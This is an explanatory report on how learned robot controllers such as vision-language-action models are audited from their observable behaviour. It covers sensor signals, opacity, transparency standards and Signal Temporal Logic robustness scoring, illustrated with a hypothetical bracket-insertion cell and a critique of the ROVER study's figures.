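# Auditing learned industrial robot controllers by their behaviour when the model cannot be read

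## How learned robot controllers work and what can be measured from outside

An industrial robot arm is a chain of motor-driven joints, usually six, with a tool or gripper (the effector) at its end. Factories have used such arms for decades to weld, paint, stack and assemble, and most of the arms follow a path that a person has written in advance. Engineers call writing this path teaching. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), of the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, describe it in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. An engineer specifies a fixed sequence of poses and adds discrete actions such as closing the gripper, and the arm replays the sequence with little feedback from its surroundings. Anyone with the program can look up why the arm turned left at a given moment. Arms made by Universal Robots even send out the number of the program line in control, according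 to the company's *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide*.

Taught paths work badly when the parts vary, as when cables bend or loose parts lie at odd angles. A learned controller, which research papers call a policy, is a trained neural network that maps what a robot senses to the motion commands it sends. Agia (2026) writes in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that the most convincing results so far have come from imitation. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and engineers train the network to reproduce the recorded commands. Kim and colleagues needed less than 20 minutes of recordings per task, while Xiaomi (2026) trained its general-purpose Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on more than 100,000 hours. The trained network is a set of numerical weights from which nobody can read the reason for a movement. Someone who traced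 a movement back to the program line in control would find, at most, the instruction that receives the network's output.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Well-known examples are π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T.

In this invented example, a vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot arm in a factory cell. The arm picks metal brackets from a bin and inserts them in a fixture, 2,000 cycles a day. Its end effector must move no faster than 250 mm/s while an operator is near, and it may press with at most 60 N during insertion.

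### From camera image to motion

Each decision starts with an observation, which consists of the latest camera images, the joint readings and an instruction such as "put the bracket in the fixture". *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps for a VLA that drives two research arms with surgical instruments. A large network first encodes the images and the instruction. This step takes the most computation, so it runs once per decision. A much smaller network then produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. In this system, each action contains target positions for the arms and instruments; other controllers output small relative movements.

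The robot usually executes only the first part of the chunk before the controller takes a new observation and predicts again. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses H for the length of the chunk and s for the number of steps executed, so successive chunks overlap by H − s steps. In the bracket cell, H is 16 and s is 8, so the controller predicts almost every moment twice, first in the unused half of one chunk and then in the executed half of the next. Real settings differ widely. The π0.5 experiments in *Boltz-Flow* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use chunks of 10 steps and execute all 10, whereas the controller in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) predicts 50 steps and executes 5.

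While the arm works through the executed part of a chunk, new images do not change the planned actions. If the bracket cell runs 20 steps a second, eight steps take 0.4 seconds, and an effector moving at 250 mm/s covers 100 mm in that time. If a bracket slips at the start of that movement, the arm still carries out the remaining actions planned for the bracket's original position. Su and colleagues treat this as the main hazard of the method in surgery, where tissue can deform or slip in the middle of a chunk.

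Twenty targets a second are also far too few for the motors. Universal Robots' arms are designed to receive 500 commands a second, so at that assumed rate other software has to supply 25 commands for every step of the chunk. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens engineers handled this problem in a packaging cell at the company's factory in Erlangen, Germany. In the software for steering the arms by hand to record demonstrations, they interpolated slow commands into fast ones and added impedance control, which makes an arm yield on contact somewhat like a spring. The servo loop runs below all this software. Many times a second, it compares each joint's target position with its measured position and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference. The loop is ordinary control software,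 which an engineer can inspect like any other program.

### Why the same scene can yield different motions

VLAs differ in how they produce the numbers in a chunk. Some divide the range of possible actions into discrete tokens and predict those, much as a language model predicts words. A growing number use diffusion or flow matching, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Both methods turn random numbers into actions. A diffusion model learns to reverse, step by step, a process that gradually adds noise to recorded actions. A flow-matching model learns a velocity field that carries noise to actions more directly, so it needs fewer steps, according to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026).

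The arithmetic of flow matching is short. If an action in the bracket cell has seven numbers, six for the joints and one for the gripper, a chunk of 16 steps has 112. The controller draws 112 random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution; call them A. The network v takes A, the observation o, the instruction l and a progress variable t that runs from 0 to 1, and returns a direction of change for every number. With ten steps, the count Jiang and colleagues use for π0.5, each step is

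A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, t, o, l)

and after the tenth, A is the action chunk. Nothing in these steps is random except the first draw. With the same network, observation and solver settings, Su and colleagues point out, the starting noise fully determines the chunk. There are variants. The controller in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise* adds fresh noise at every step, because it goes on learning by trial and error, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) builds the starting point from recently executed actions. Gaussian noise was still the default in π0 and π0.5 when Jiang and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

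Designers accept the randomness because most tasks have several good solutions. A robot can grip a bracket from the left or the right, but a network that must give a single answer tends to average its demonstrations and may close the gripper somewhere in between. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*. They also ran one pretrained VLA repeatedly on the same task scenario, changing only the noise. Some runs (attempts at the task from start to finish) succeeded and others failed. The first chunks may differ only slightly, but each chunk changes what the cameras see next, so the differences add up over a run.

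It is harder to say how much of a controller's failure rate comes from the random draw. Jiang and colleagues left the weights of π0.5 untouched and replaced only the Gaussian noise with starting values chosen by a second trained model. Average success on the 40 simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark rose from 94.65% to 98.55%, which eliminated nearly three quarters of the failures. That figure probably overstates the share of failures due to the draw, because the second model also sees the scene and adds information of its own. The result does show that the unchanged network could already produce better action chunks in many of the runs that failed. An auditor who sees one good insertion from a given bin position has seen only one draw, and the next attempt from the same position may go differently.

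### The signals an arm gives off

An outside computer can still take measurements from the arm without access to the neural network that controls it. Universal Robots' guide lists well over a hundred values that a computer can read this way, up to 500 times a second. The table gives the main groups, plus two that usually need separate equipment.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
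|---|---|---|
| Joint positions, target and measured | The path ordered, the path taken and the gap between them | Whether the bracket moved with the arm |
| Joint speeds | Hesitation, jerks, sudden corrections | Why the arm hesitated |
| Motor currents | Effort in each joint | Whether load, friction or contact caused the effort |
| Effector pose and speed | Where the tool is and how fast it travels | How fast the elbow travels, which needs its own signal |
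| Contact force | How hard the tool presses | Which surface it presses on |
| Gripper state | Whether the gripper has received a command to close, and often whether it has closed | Whether it holds one bracket, two or none |
| Stop events | When the arm stopped and which type of stop it was | Whether the stop was necessary |
| Camera video | What happened to the part | Anything hidden from view, and most forces |

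"Force" can mean several things on the same arm. Universal Robots provides a raw sensor reading, a value corrected for the weight of the payload, and a value derived from the joint currents. Doosan Robotics lists calibrated sensor data separately from an estimated force at the tool. If somebody has entered the wrong payload, the corrected value will be wrong, and so will any check of that value against 60 N. For the gripper, Universal Robots reports the electrical inputs, outputs and current at the tool connector but has no field for how far the fingers are open, so that figure has to come from the gripper itself.

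The status code for a stop event distinguishes between protective, safeguard and emergency stops. Another code gives the reason whenever the arm runs slower than programmed, for example because the tool has reached its speed limit. A safety controller separate from the learned one enforces these limits.

The record can also have gaps, because the arm's computer skips some packets and sends only the newest data when it runs short of capacity. A recording with gaps may look complete unless it includes the timestamp or the step counter. This interface does not carry video, so somebody has to record it separately and align the clocks.

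Video and force measurements can each reveal faults that the other misses. In Neuromeka's cell, which pushes motor cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, a stuck cable was hard to distinguish in the camera images, but a load cell under the motor seat detected it. Two of the 324 insertions still failed because the software registered success before the cable was fully seated, and the operator found these failures in a routine quality check. Checking whether the part is right may therefore require measuring the part itself, however detailed the record of the arm.

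### The action commanded and the motion that resulted

The word "command" can be misleading here. The target positions in Universal Robots' list are the ones that the arm's own software is pursuing at that instant, after interpolation and any slowing. They are not the action chunk, which exists on the computer that runs the network and is lost unless someone saves it there.

Suppose the VLA in the bracket cell commands a speed of 400 mm/s while the operator is close, and the safety controller holds the arm to 250 mm/s. The measured and target speeds both comply, and a recording of the arm alone shows nothing wrong except perhaps a code for limited speed. Only the saved chunk shows that the VLA commanded a forbidden speed, and what that speed was. An auditor will want to know this because the limit may be set incorrectly next time.

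A gap between target and measured position suggests a cause other than the learned model's decision. The arm may have hit something, picked up a part that is too heavy, or developed a worn joint. Universal Robots expresses the gap as a ratio and triggers a protective stop when it reaches 1.0. With impedance control, some gap is intended because the arm is meant to yield on contact. A poor motion is therefore weak evidence of a poor decision until somebody has compared the target and measured positions.

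Many controllers don't command force directly. If the actions are positions, a chunk might only command the arm to move 3 mm deeper into the fixture. That command might produce 5 N with a well-aligned bracket and 80 N with a jammed one, depending on how stiff the arm and the fixture are. An auditor can check the speed limit against both the command and the motion, but for such a controller can check the 60 N limit only against the force measured during the motion.

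### Where learned controllers work in 2026

Most factory use is still at the pilot stage (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The strongest published factory result is probably Neuromeka's. Its cell ran on a live production line for 5 hours 10 minutes and made 108 motors, and 99.4% of the insertion-and-soldering operations succeeded. This was partly because small task-specific networks did only the grasping, inserting and soldering, while taught motions handled the structured parts of the job. A version of π0.5 trained on the same data did worse at insertion than both Neuromeka's networks and conventional automation.

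VLAs have performed less well on the factory floor. Siemens collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours, to train π0.5 to put accessory bags into boxes, but Zhu and colleagues report that the final success rate fell short of expectations. The company is nevertheless developing robots to unpack factory deliveries, according to *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026). Xiaomi put a humanoid robot on a nut-installation station in its car plant, and Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* relays the company's claim that the robot worked for three hours with 90.2% success. *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*, a model for the Kuavo humanoid, averaged 49.7% on 20 industrial tasks, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier model tested.

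VLAs are further along in warehouses, where Nomagic, a Polish-American company, uses one for paying customers, including the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* that, by the company's figures, the VLA roughly halved how often a robot got stuck and needed a person. Nomagic acknowledges that its VLAs do not yet reach 99.9% on their own, and it still uses its older, conventional software to catch their errors and enforce safety. The robot maker Humanoid, in *KinetIQ Ascend*, sets the same 99.9% target for production lines. In the bracket cell, a 99.9% success rate would mean two failed cycles a day, compared with 196 at Xiaomi's 90.2%.

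## What opacity, randomness and behavioural transparency mean

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three kinds of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Any of these can prevent someone from using the controller's file of weights to learn why the arm in the bracket cell swung left. The supplier may refuse to hand over the file. The supplier may give it to a plant engineer who has never worked with neural networks. Or a specialist may have the file, the training code and unlimited time, and still be unable to explain the movement.

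A clause in the purchase contract ends secrecy, and a consultant supplies missing expertise, but neither addresses the mismatch. The philosopher Creel therefore sets secrecy and inexpertise aside in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* and considers only the opacity that skilled people face even with full access.

Internal opacity means only that last condition, the inability to tell from the model's weights and activations why it produced an action. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A controller is internally opaque to a competent person if they have the weights, the camera images, the starting noise and every activation from one decision, but still cannot say what in the scene sent the arm left or what change would have sent it right.

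Creel quotes a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys in which a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can also refer to a property of the system itself. Humphreys's usage suits an auditor better, because a controller that nobody can read today may become partly readable as methods for interpreting activations improve, even if its weights don't change.

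All of the network's arithmetic can be inspected, but there is too much of it for a person to follow. Creel discusses a criterion from Zachary Lipton, who calls a model "simulatable" if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Suppose the network in the bracket cell has three billion weights and uses each of them once per decision. A reader who did one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 95 years to work through a single action chunk. The result would be the same chunk the robot had already produced, and the reader would still not know how much any part of the network had contributed to it or why.

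Creel divides transparency into three forms, and a learned controller does well on two of them. Structural transparency is knowledge of how code carries out an algorithm, and the code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, which a programmer can follow. Run transparency is knowledge of a single execution, including the hardware and input data, and engineers can get it by recording these details. The learned controller lacks functional transparency, which is knowledge of the rule that turns inputs into outputs, because knowing how the network was trained doesn't tell engineers what rule it learned.

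Run transparency can matter because reading the algorithm or the code does not reveal some faults. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. In the bracket cell, the equivalent might be a camera that someone has knocked 5 mm out of place, or a computer that has loaded last month's weights.

### Opacity and randomness are independent

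Opacity and randomness are separate properties, though people tend to confuse them because both make a robot hard to predict. An engineer can make a controller's random choices repeatable without being able to read its model. A computer usually makes random numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A 20-second cycle takes 50 decisions, each using 112 random numbers to produce a chunk. The engineer can save all 5,600 numbers or regenerate them from one seed. With the saved observations and the same software and hardware settings, the engineer can rerun every decision and get the same chunks.

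*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that engineers can build any system to be fully reproducible, even one that needs randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice. The first claim is close to right for computation, but it does not extend to the physical cell, where no bracket lands in the bin the same way twice. Even a perfect rerun does not explain the robot's behaviour, so an engineer who reproduces the swing to the left has no better idea why it happened.

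Now suppose the engineer always replaces the 112 random numbers with zeros. The controller becomes deterministic, so identical images and joint readings give identical chunks, but its weights are no easier to read. A program can also be random and still readable. For example, a taught program might free a jammed bracket by nudging it in a random direction, and anyone could read the line that does so.

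Variation between runs does not prove that a controller samples at random. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), whose own robot followed a hand-written plan, remark in *Improving Robot Transparency* that a complex control strategy in a complex environment produces behaviour that does not repeat.

Keeping the two ideas apart helps when investigating a failure. The engineer can hold the saved images fixed and sample the noise a hundred times. If 97 of the resulting chunks go left, the scene largely determined the direction; if about half do, the noise did. The engineer can also hold the noise fixed and change the image, for instance by moving the bracket. These experiments show which inputs the action depends on, which explains much of a single movement without anyone having to interpret the model's weights.

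### Behavioural transparency and the words around it

Behavioural transparency is the degree to which an outsider can observe, measure and check what a controller does. Observing the insertion takes a signal that responds to it, measuring it takes units and a known accuracy, and checking it takes a written requirement, such as the 60 N limit. If a cell has good joint sensors but no force sensor, an outsider can measure the robot's speed but can tell almost nothing about how hard it presses. Fitting a load cell increases behavioural transparency without changing the network.

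Robot researchers mostly use "transparency" to mean something other than behavioural transparency. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham and Theodorou, 2017) uses it to mean the extent to which a user has access to the robot's internal state and decision making. By that definition, a bracket cell that logs every joint 500 times a second but runs a VLA nobody can read is barely transparent. A vendor who calls the cell "transparent" rather than "behaviourally transparent" is therefore making a much larger claim, that users have access to the robot's internal state and decision making.

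Legibility concerns the effect of a motion on someone watching. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two inferences that run in opposite directions:

- Legibility: from the motion seen so far to the goal. A legible motion lets an onlooker work out the goal quickly and confidently.
- Predictability: from a known goal to the motion. A predictable motion is the one the onlooker would have expected.

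Dragan and colleagues model both properties with cost functions, assuming that people expect a robot to act efficiently. Suppose two brackets lie side by side in the bin. The efficient reach for the right-hand one is almost straight, and at first it could be heading for either bracket. A reach that swings wide to the right reveals the target early but follows a path that nobody would have expected. Their experiments supported their prediction that the two properties can conflict.

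An operator standing next to the arm has good reason to want to understand its movements and predict them. An auditor can manage without doing either if the log is detailed enough to check every millimetre of movement. If nobody recorded a movement, the auditor can't check it, even if it was obvious to anyone watching.

In *Explanation through behavior*, Belkaid proposes that designers could build robots whose gaze and gestures show people something about the processing inside. Psychologists infer mental processes from what people do, and a robot's actions are likewise the product of its control algorithm. Belkaid acknowledges that in much of the existing research an experimenter steers the gestures or a script triggers them, so they reveal little about the algorithm, and that observers have sometimes misread them. Most factory arms also lack a face for such expressions.

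In *IEEE P7001*, which describes a draft transparency standard, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) define explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making processes. An explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Kroll warns of "just-so" stories and notes that a system's wrong answers come with explanations too. Creel describes LIME, a method that queries a model from outside and fits a simple linear formula to its outputs around one case. The formula may be clear, but it only approximates the model.

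Auditability also depends on institutions. A cell is auditable if an independent person can obtain the records, establish that they are complete and compare them with a stated requirement. The owner of the bracket cell might measure everything but show the records to nobody, and the cell would then not be auditable. Even when the authorities receive the records, they sometimes fail to act on them, as Kroll observes. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and having the power to govern it.

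### Transparent to whom?

In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield argued that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, and that different people need to find out different things. Both ideas went into the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, which the engineering association IEEE later adopted as IEEE 7001. The draft names five groups of stakeholders and gives each its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). An assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. The table shows how the draft's requirements would apply to the bracket cell.

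| Stakeholder | In the bracket cell | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The operator | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if …?" |
| Public and bystanders | A visitor on the factory floor | A machine that is recognisable as one | Information about the data it records |
| Safety certifiers | An outside test engineer | Evidence of how the maker tested the system | Source code, test materials and the origin of the training data |
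| Accident investigators | Whoever arrives after an injury | A recording of the surroundings, then a time-stamped log of inputs and outputs | The reasons for high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | An expert in a damages case | Certified quality management | Complete audit trails of how the company managed risk |

The investigator can use nearly all of the motion records, but the operator has no use for 500 readings a second and would much rather know whether the robot's last pause was normal. Wortham and Theodorou describe a study of robots in a community hospital in the United States, where nurses kept asking whether the robot was supposed to do that or whether they had done something wrong. The nurses sometimes mistook correct behaviour for a fault.

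The investigators' scale shows the limits of measuring a robot from outside. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, which is behavioural transparency almost by definition. Level 3 adds a standard format and the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. A hand-written planner can record the rule that fired as the reason, but a VLA may produce an action chunk without producing anything an engineer could record as a reason. Because the levels for investigators are cumulative, a cell without recorded reasons would rate no higher than level 3, even if it had good software for displaying its logs (level 5).

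Winfield and colleagues ask whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand the behaviour that emerges, and they give deep neural networks as an example. In one worked example, they specify level 3 for a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, judging level 4 unnecessary because the machine has only a few behaviours and does not learn. A VLA whose weights stay fixed after training does not learn during use either, but nobody could list its behaviours. It therefore needs level 4 more than the vacuum cleaner does, but can't easily reach it.

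### Is behaviour enough for understanding?

Kroll would say that this emphasis is misplaced. People build a system for a purpose, and whoever deploys it has decided that it is fit for that purpose. That decision must rest on grounds that others can examine. Kroll calls understanding a system from its goals and design "intensional". "Extensional" understanding comes from its inputs, outputs and outcomes, and remains possible when the design is unavailable. On this view, no system is wholly inscrutable, and people who call one a black box are focusing on how it works inside when they should be asking what it is for, how its owners tested it and who chose to rely on it.

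There is good evidence that a system's outputs can reveal what nobody had noticed. Kroll's best example is a review of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, by the news organisation ProPublica. By comparing scores with what later happened, ProPublica found that black arrestees wrongly received a high-risk rating nearly twice as often as white arrestees. The comparison did not explain this disparity, which follows mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates combined with the requirement that a score mean the same thing for everyone.

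Creel reports a similar case from cosmology. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors previously unknown to their field. The comparison showed that something was wrong, but people then had to work on the code to fix it, and that second step is the hard one with a learned controller.

The main reply comes from Wortham and Theodorou at the University of Bath, who write that as robot reasoning grows more complex, debugging from observable behaviour alone becomes increasingly hard, even for the robot's designers and for technical specialists. They state this from experience and do not measure it, though the Bath group did measure how well ordinary people understand a robot they are watching.

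The robot was a small tracked vehicle that searched a pen for humans. Its hand-written plan had six "drives", such as roaming, avoiding obstacles and protecting its motors, in order of priority. Wortham and colleagues showed 22 people a five-minute video of the robot, and showed 23 others the same video beside a live display of which drive was active. Both groups then described what the robot was doing and why, and a marker who did not know which group each person was in scored the answers from 0 to 6. The group that saw only the robot averaged 1.86, and the group that also saw the display averaged 3.39. In a repeat with 55 adults who watched the robot in person at a Bristol science centre, those who saw the display again did better.

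Watching a robot evidently makes people more confident that they understand it more readily than it improves their understanding. In the study, 68% of the people who only watched said that they understood the robot's objective, but many participants credited it with aims and abilities far beyond the ones it had.

The experiment is limited evidence against Kroll, though. The viewers were novices who had no instruments or design documents and could not move an obstacle to see what happened. Wortham and colleagues also call the observer's mental model a separate issue from verifying what a robot does. Their remedy depended on a plan with six named drives, whereas a display of the bracket controller's activations would show only a large set of numbers with no such names.

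The disagreement is partly over what "understand" means. Kroll is right that inputs, outputs and outcomes can show, within the limits of the testing, whether the controller is fit to insert brackets at under 60 N. But the Bath researchers are probably right that watching the arm reveals little about why it hesitates over every tenth bracket or what to change in the training data. Kroll concedes that audits can never guarantee to uncover a system's mechanism. Creel adds that, on leading accounts of scientific explanation, the inputs and outputs of a black box are not enough to explain anything. A behavioural audit can therefore show that a controller is unfit without giving its maker much help in repairing it.

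### Three cases that test the definitions

Suppose two controllers have each made 1,000 insertions and left identical traces (time-stamped records of measured signals). One finds the fixture by its edges, while the other has learned to use a strip of yellow tape that happens to lie at a fixed distance from the fixture. Their behaviour is equally transparent, and any check of speed or force must give the same result for both. Then a cleaner replaces the tape 20 mm to one side, and the second controller drives a bracket into the rim. Kroll gives a similar example of a credit model that judges borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which may predict income well enough until people learn to dress better when they apply for loans. An auditor who suspects the tape can expose the difference by moving it, but nothing in the traces would give them a reason to suspect it.

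In the second case there is one trace and no record of the scene. The effector reached 320 mm/s at 10:14 and swerved by 80 mm halfway through the movement. The trace does not show whether an operator was near, and so whether the 250 mm/s limit applied. The controller may have swerved to avoid somebody's hand, or it may have reacted to a reflection. The force peaked at 45 N, which was within the limit whether or not anyone was near. A signal from a sensor that detects people would show whether the speed limit applied, but explaining the swerve would require the camera images. It therefore makes little sense to call a controller behaviourally transparent without specifying the requirement and the instruments used to check it.

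The third controller has excellent instruments and full video. It has made 10,000 good insertions, all on the day shift with dry, matt brackets. Next week a new supplier's brackets will arrive with a film of oil on them, and the controller will crush one in five. No extra sensor could have revealed this in the existing record, because the behaviour had not yet happened. The cell was fully behaviourally transparent, but behavioural transparency covers only the conditions that have been tried. An accurate description of the record would say that all 10,000 successes were in daylight with dry brackets.

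## From a motion trace to a verdict on one run

A cell that inserts 2,000 brackets a day produces far more traces than anyone can look through, so a program has to check them, and the program needs exact rules. A rule such as "keep to 250 mm/s while an operator is near" doesn't specify what distance counts as near, whether a single reading of 251 mm/s is a violation, or how to handle missing packets. Somebody must decide these points before the first trace arrives.

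Engineers often write the result in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is the version for measured signals. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) defines it and describes a software library for scoring traces against STL rules. Rules are built from comparisons between a signal and a fixed number. The score of a comparison is its margin, so a speed of 180 mm/s scores +70 against a limit of 250 mm/s. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the higher of two scores, and "and" takes the lower. Three other operators extend the scoring to periods of time.

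| Operator | Example from the bracket cell | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The speed stays at or below 250 mm/s | The lowest margin in the period |
| Eventually | The bracket reaches a depth of 20 mm within 3 seconds | The highest margin in the period |
| Until | The grip stays at 15 N or more until the bracket is 20 mm deep | For each moment, the lower of the depth margin then and the worst grip margin before it; the best of these results counts |

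The final number is the robustness value. It is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if the trace violates it, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive.

Suppose an operator is near and four consecutive readings are 180, 240, 262 and 210 mm/s. Their margins below the 250 mm/s limit are +70, +10, −12 and +40. The run's score is the lowest margin, −12, which means it broke the limit by 12 mm/s. This suits a safety limit, since an hour of slow movement does not make up for one movement that is too fast. However, a run that breaks the limit once can score the same as a run that breaks it fifty times.

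For the "until" rule, suppose the grip readings are 22, 19, 18 and 3 N and the depth readings are 5, 12, 21 and 21 mm. The bracket passes 20 mm at the third reading, with 1 mm to spare, and the weakest grip before that was 19 N, which is 4 N above the minimum. The robustness is 1, the smaller of these margins, because no other reading gives a higher value. The drop to 3 N doesn't lower it because the bracket was already in place. However, the calculation compares 1 mm with 4 N as if they were in the same unit. Engineers can first divide each margin by an agreed tolerance, but the score then depends partly on the tolerances they chose.

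### When measurement error leaves the verdict open

Robustness measures how much added noise it would take to change the verdict on a signal, according to *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023), so an auditor can compare it directly with the instrument's accuracy. If the speed readings in the bracket cell may be wrong by up to 15 mm/s, the reading of 262 mm/s could come from a true speed between 247 and 277 mm/s. The true robustness is then between −27 and +3, so the verdict is undecided.

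The reading of 240 mm/s would also have left the run undecided on its own, because the true speed could have been 255. With this instrument, a run clearly passes only if every reading is at or below 235 mm/s, and clearly violates the limit only if at least one is above 265. A company that counts undecided runs as passes would accept readings up to 265, and so true speeds up to 280.

The robustness score can be too low to confirm that a run complied, even when the data are sufficient to confirm it. For example, a rule might allow a force of at most 60 N, or a force above 60 N if the arm is already backing away. Suppose the arm is clearly backing away and the sensor reads 60.5 N, give or take 2 N. The run complies whatever the true force was, but its robustness is only 0.5, well within the sensor error. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays*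 (2024) describes this general weakness, in which the usual scoring gives sound verdicts but misses some that the data would support. An engineer can fix this example by rewriting the rule as "at most 60 N, or already backing away", which means the same thing but gets a much higher score.

A verdict can also miss what happens between readings. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a program that treats a signal as a series of samples scores only the sampled instants. If the arm can speed up or slow down at no more than 2,000 mm/s², its speed could rise at most 2 mm/s above two equal readings taken 2 milliseconds apart. If the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, its speed could rise by 100 mm/s and fall back without being recorded.

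### A force rule with a recovery time

The bracket cell's engineers might add a rule for what should happen if the arm exceeds its 60 N limit: the force must drop to 20 N or less within 0.3 seconds. In STL this becomes

always ( if force > 60, then eventually within 0.3 s: force ≤ 20 )

where "if A, then B" is short for "not A, or B". Suppose the force, read every 0.1 seconds, goes 35, 64, 58, 41, 18, 12 N. Against the plain limit the run scores −4 N. It passes the recovery rule by 2 N, because the force had fallen to 18 N three readings after the peak.

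That pass leaves no margin for timing error, since the 18 N reading came exactly 0.3 seconds after the 64 N one. If either timestamp could be a few milliseconds out, the arm may have missed the deadline. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) handles such cases by giving each event a range of possible times and allowing "inconclusive" as a verdict. A sensor that reports everything 40 milliseconds late doesn't change the gap between the two readings, but jitter that differs from one reading to the next does. The constant delay becomes a problem when a rule combines two devices, such as a load cell and a scanner that detects people.

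Conditional rules can also produce misleadingly mild scores. In another run, the force reaches 61 N and then stays at 59 N for a second. That is still 39 N above the target, but the robustness is only −1 because the run would have complied if the force had peaked 1 N lower. Yamaguchi and colleagues partly address this by labelling some signals as inputs, holding them fixed and scoring only the response. That works when the trigger and the response are separate signals, but here both are the same force.

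A run in which the force never exceeds 60 N satisfies the recovery rule without testing it. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The cell could log 10,000 passes of the rule without a single recovery, so an auditor should check how often the force exceeded 60 N as well as how often the rule held.

### A regulator who sees only traces

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland turned this kind of scoring into *ROVER*, a procedure for regulators. The regulator, who cannot inspect the controller, writes STL rules, scores a batch of traces and sends recommendations to the designer, who retrains the controller and submits new traces. The researchers acted as both regulator and designer. They tried the procedure on a driver for the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with three rules for each and 100 runs per model. Both controllers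 had learned by trial and error. The Mario Kart driver sampled its actions, so its runs differed even from an identical start.

The table gives the results before and after retraining. The last column averages only the runs that broke the rule.

| Rule | Runs that comply | Average score | Worst score | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 | −11.45 → −5.25 |
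| Kart: after leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: after starting a sharp turn, do not accelerate until it levels out | 87% → 95% | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 | −1.56 → −2.13 |
| Robot: after turning sharply, turn gently again within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 | −0.48 → −0.31 |
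| Robot: after coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 | −0.14 → −0.13 |

Compliance rose for every rule, but the other columns should be read carefully. Before retraining, the kart broke the speed limit in 70 of the 100 runs, by more than 11 km/h on average. Its average score on that rule was still −0.13, just short of compliance, because the wide margins of the other 30 runs nearly cancelled out the violations. An average across runs is therefore a poor measure of whether a controller keeps to a safety limit.

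Staying on track improved most, from 8% of runs to 99%, yet the worst violation stayed at −19. That score probably records only that the kart failed to return in time, whether it came back a moment late or never. It therefore can't establish that the one remaining failure was as severe as the earlier ones. The averages fit exactly if every compliant run scored +1 and every failed run −19, and the scores probably come from code numbers for types of surface.

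The number of runs that violated the acceleration rule fell from 13 to 5, but the average violation got worse, apparently because the milder failures had gone and the serious ones remained.

*ROVER* reports an average gain of 43.8 percentage points, but the gains in its tables (53, 91, 8, 27, 36 and 22 points) average 39.5. For the robot's turning rule, the table shows a gain of 27 points but the caption gives 53, and using 53 raises the average to 43.8. The abstract also reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on a real TurtleBot3. For the real-robot trials, however, the paper gives no compliance rates, only hand-drawn paths, one of which is smoother. The 27 almost certainly comes from the simulation results, which show a rise from 9% to 36%.

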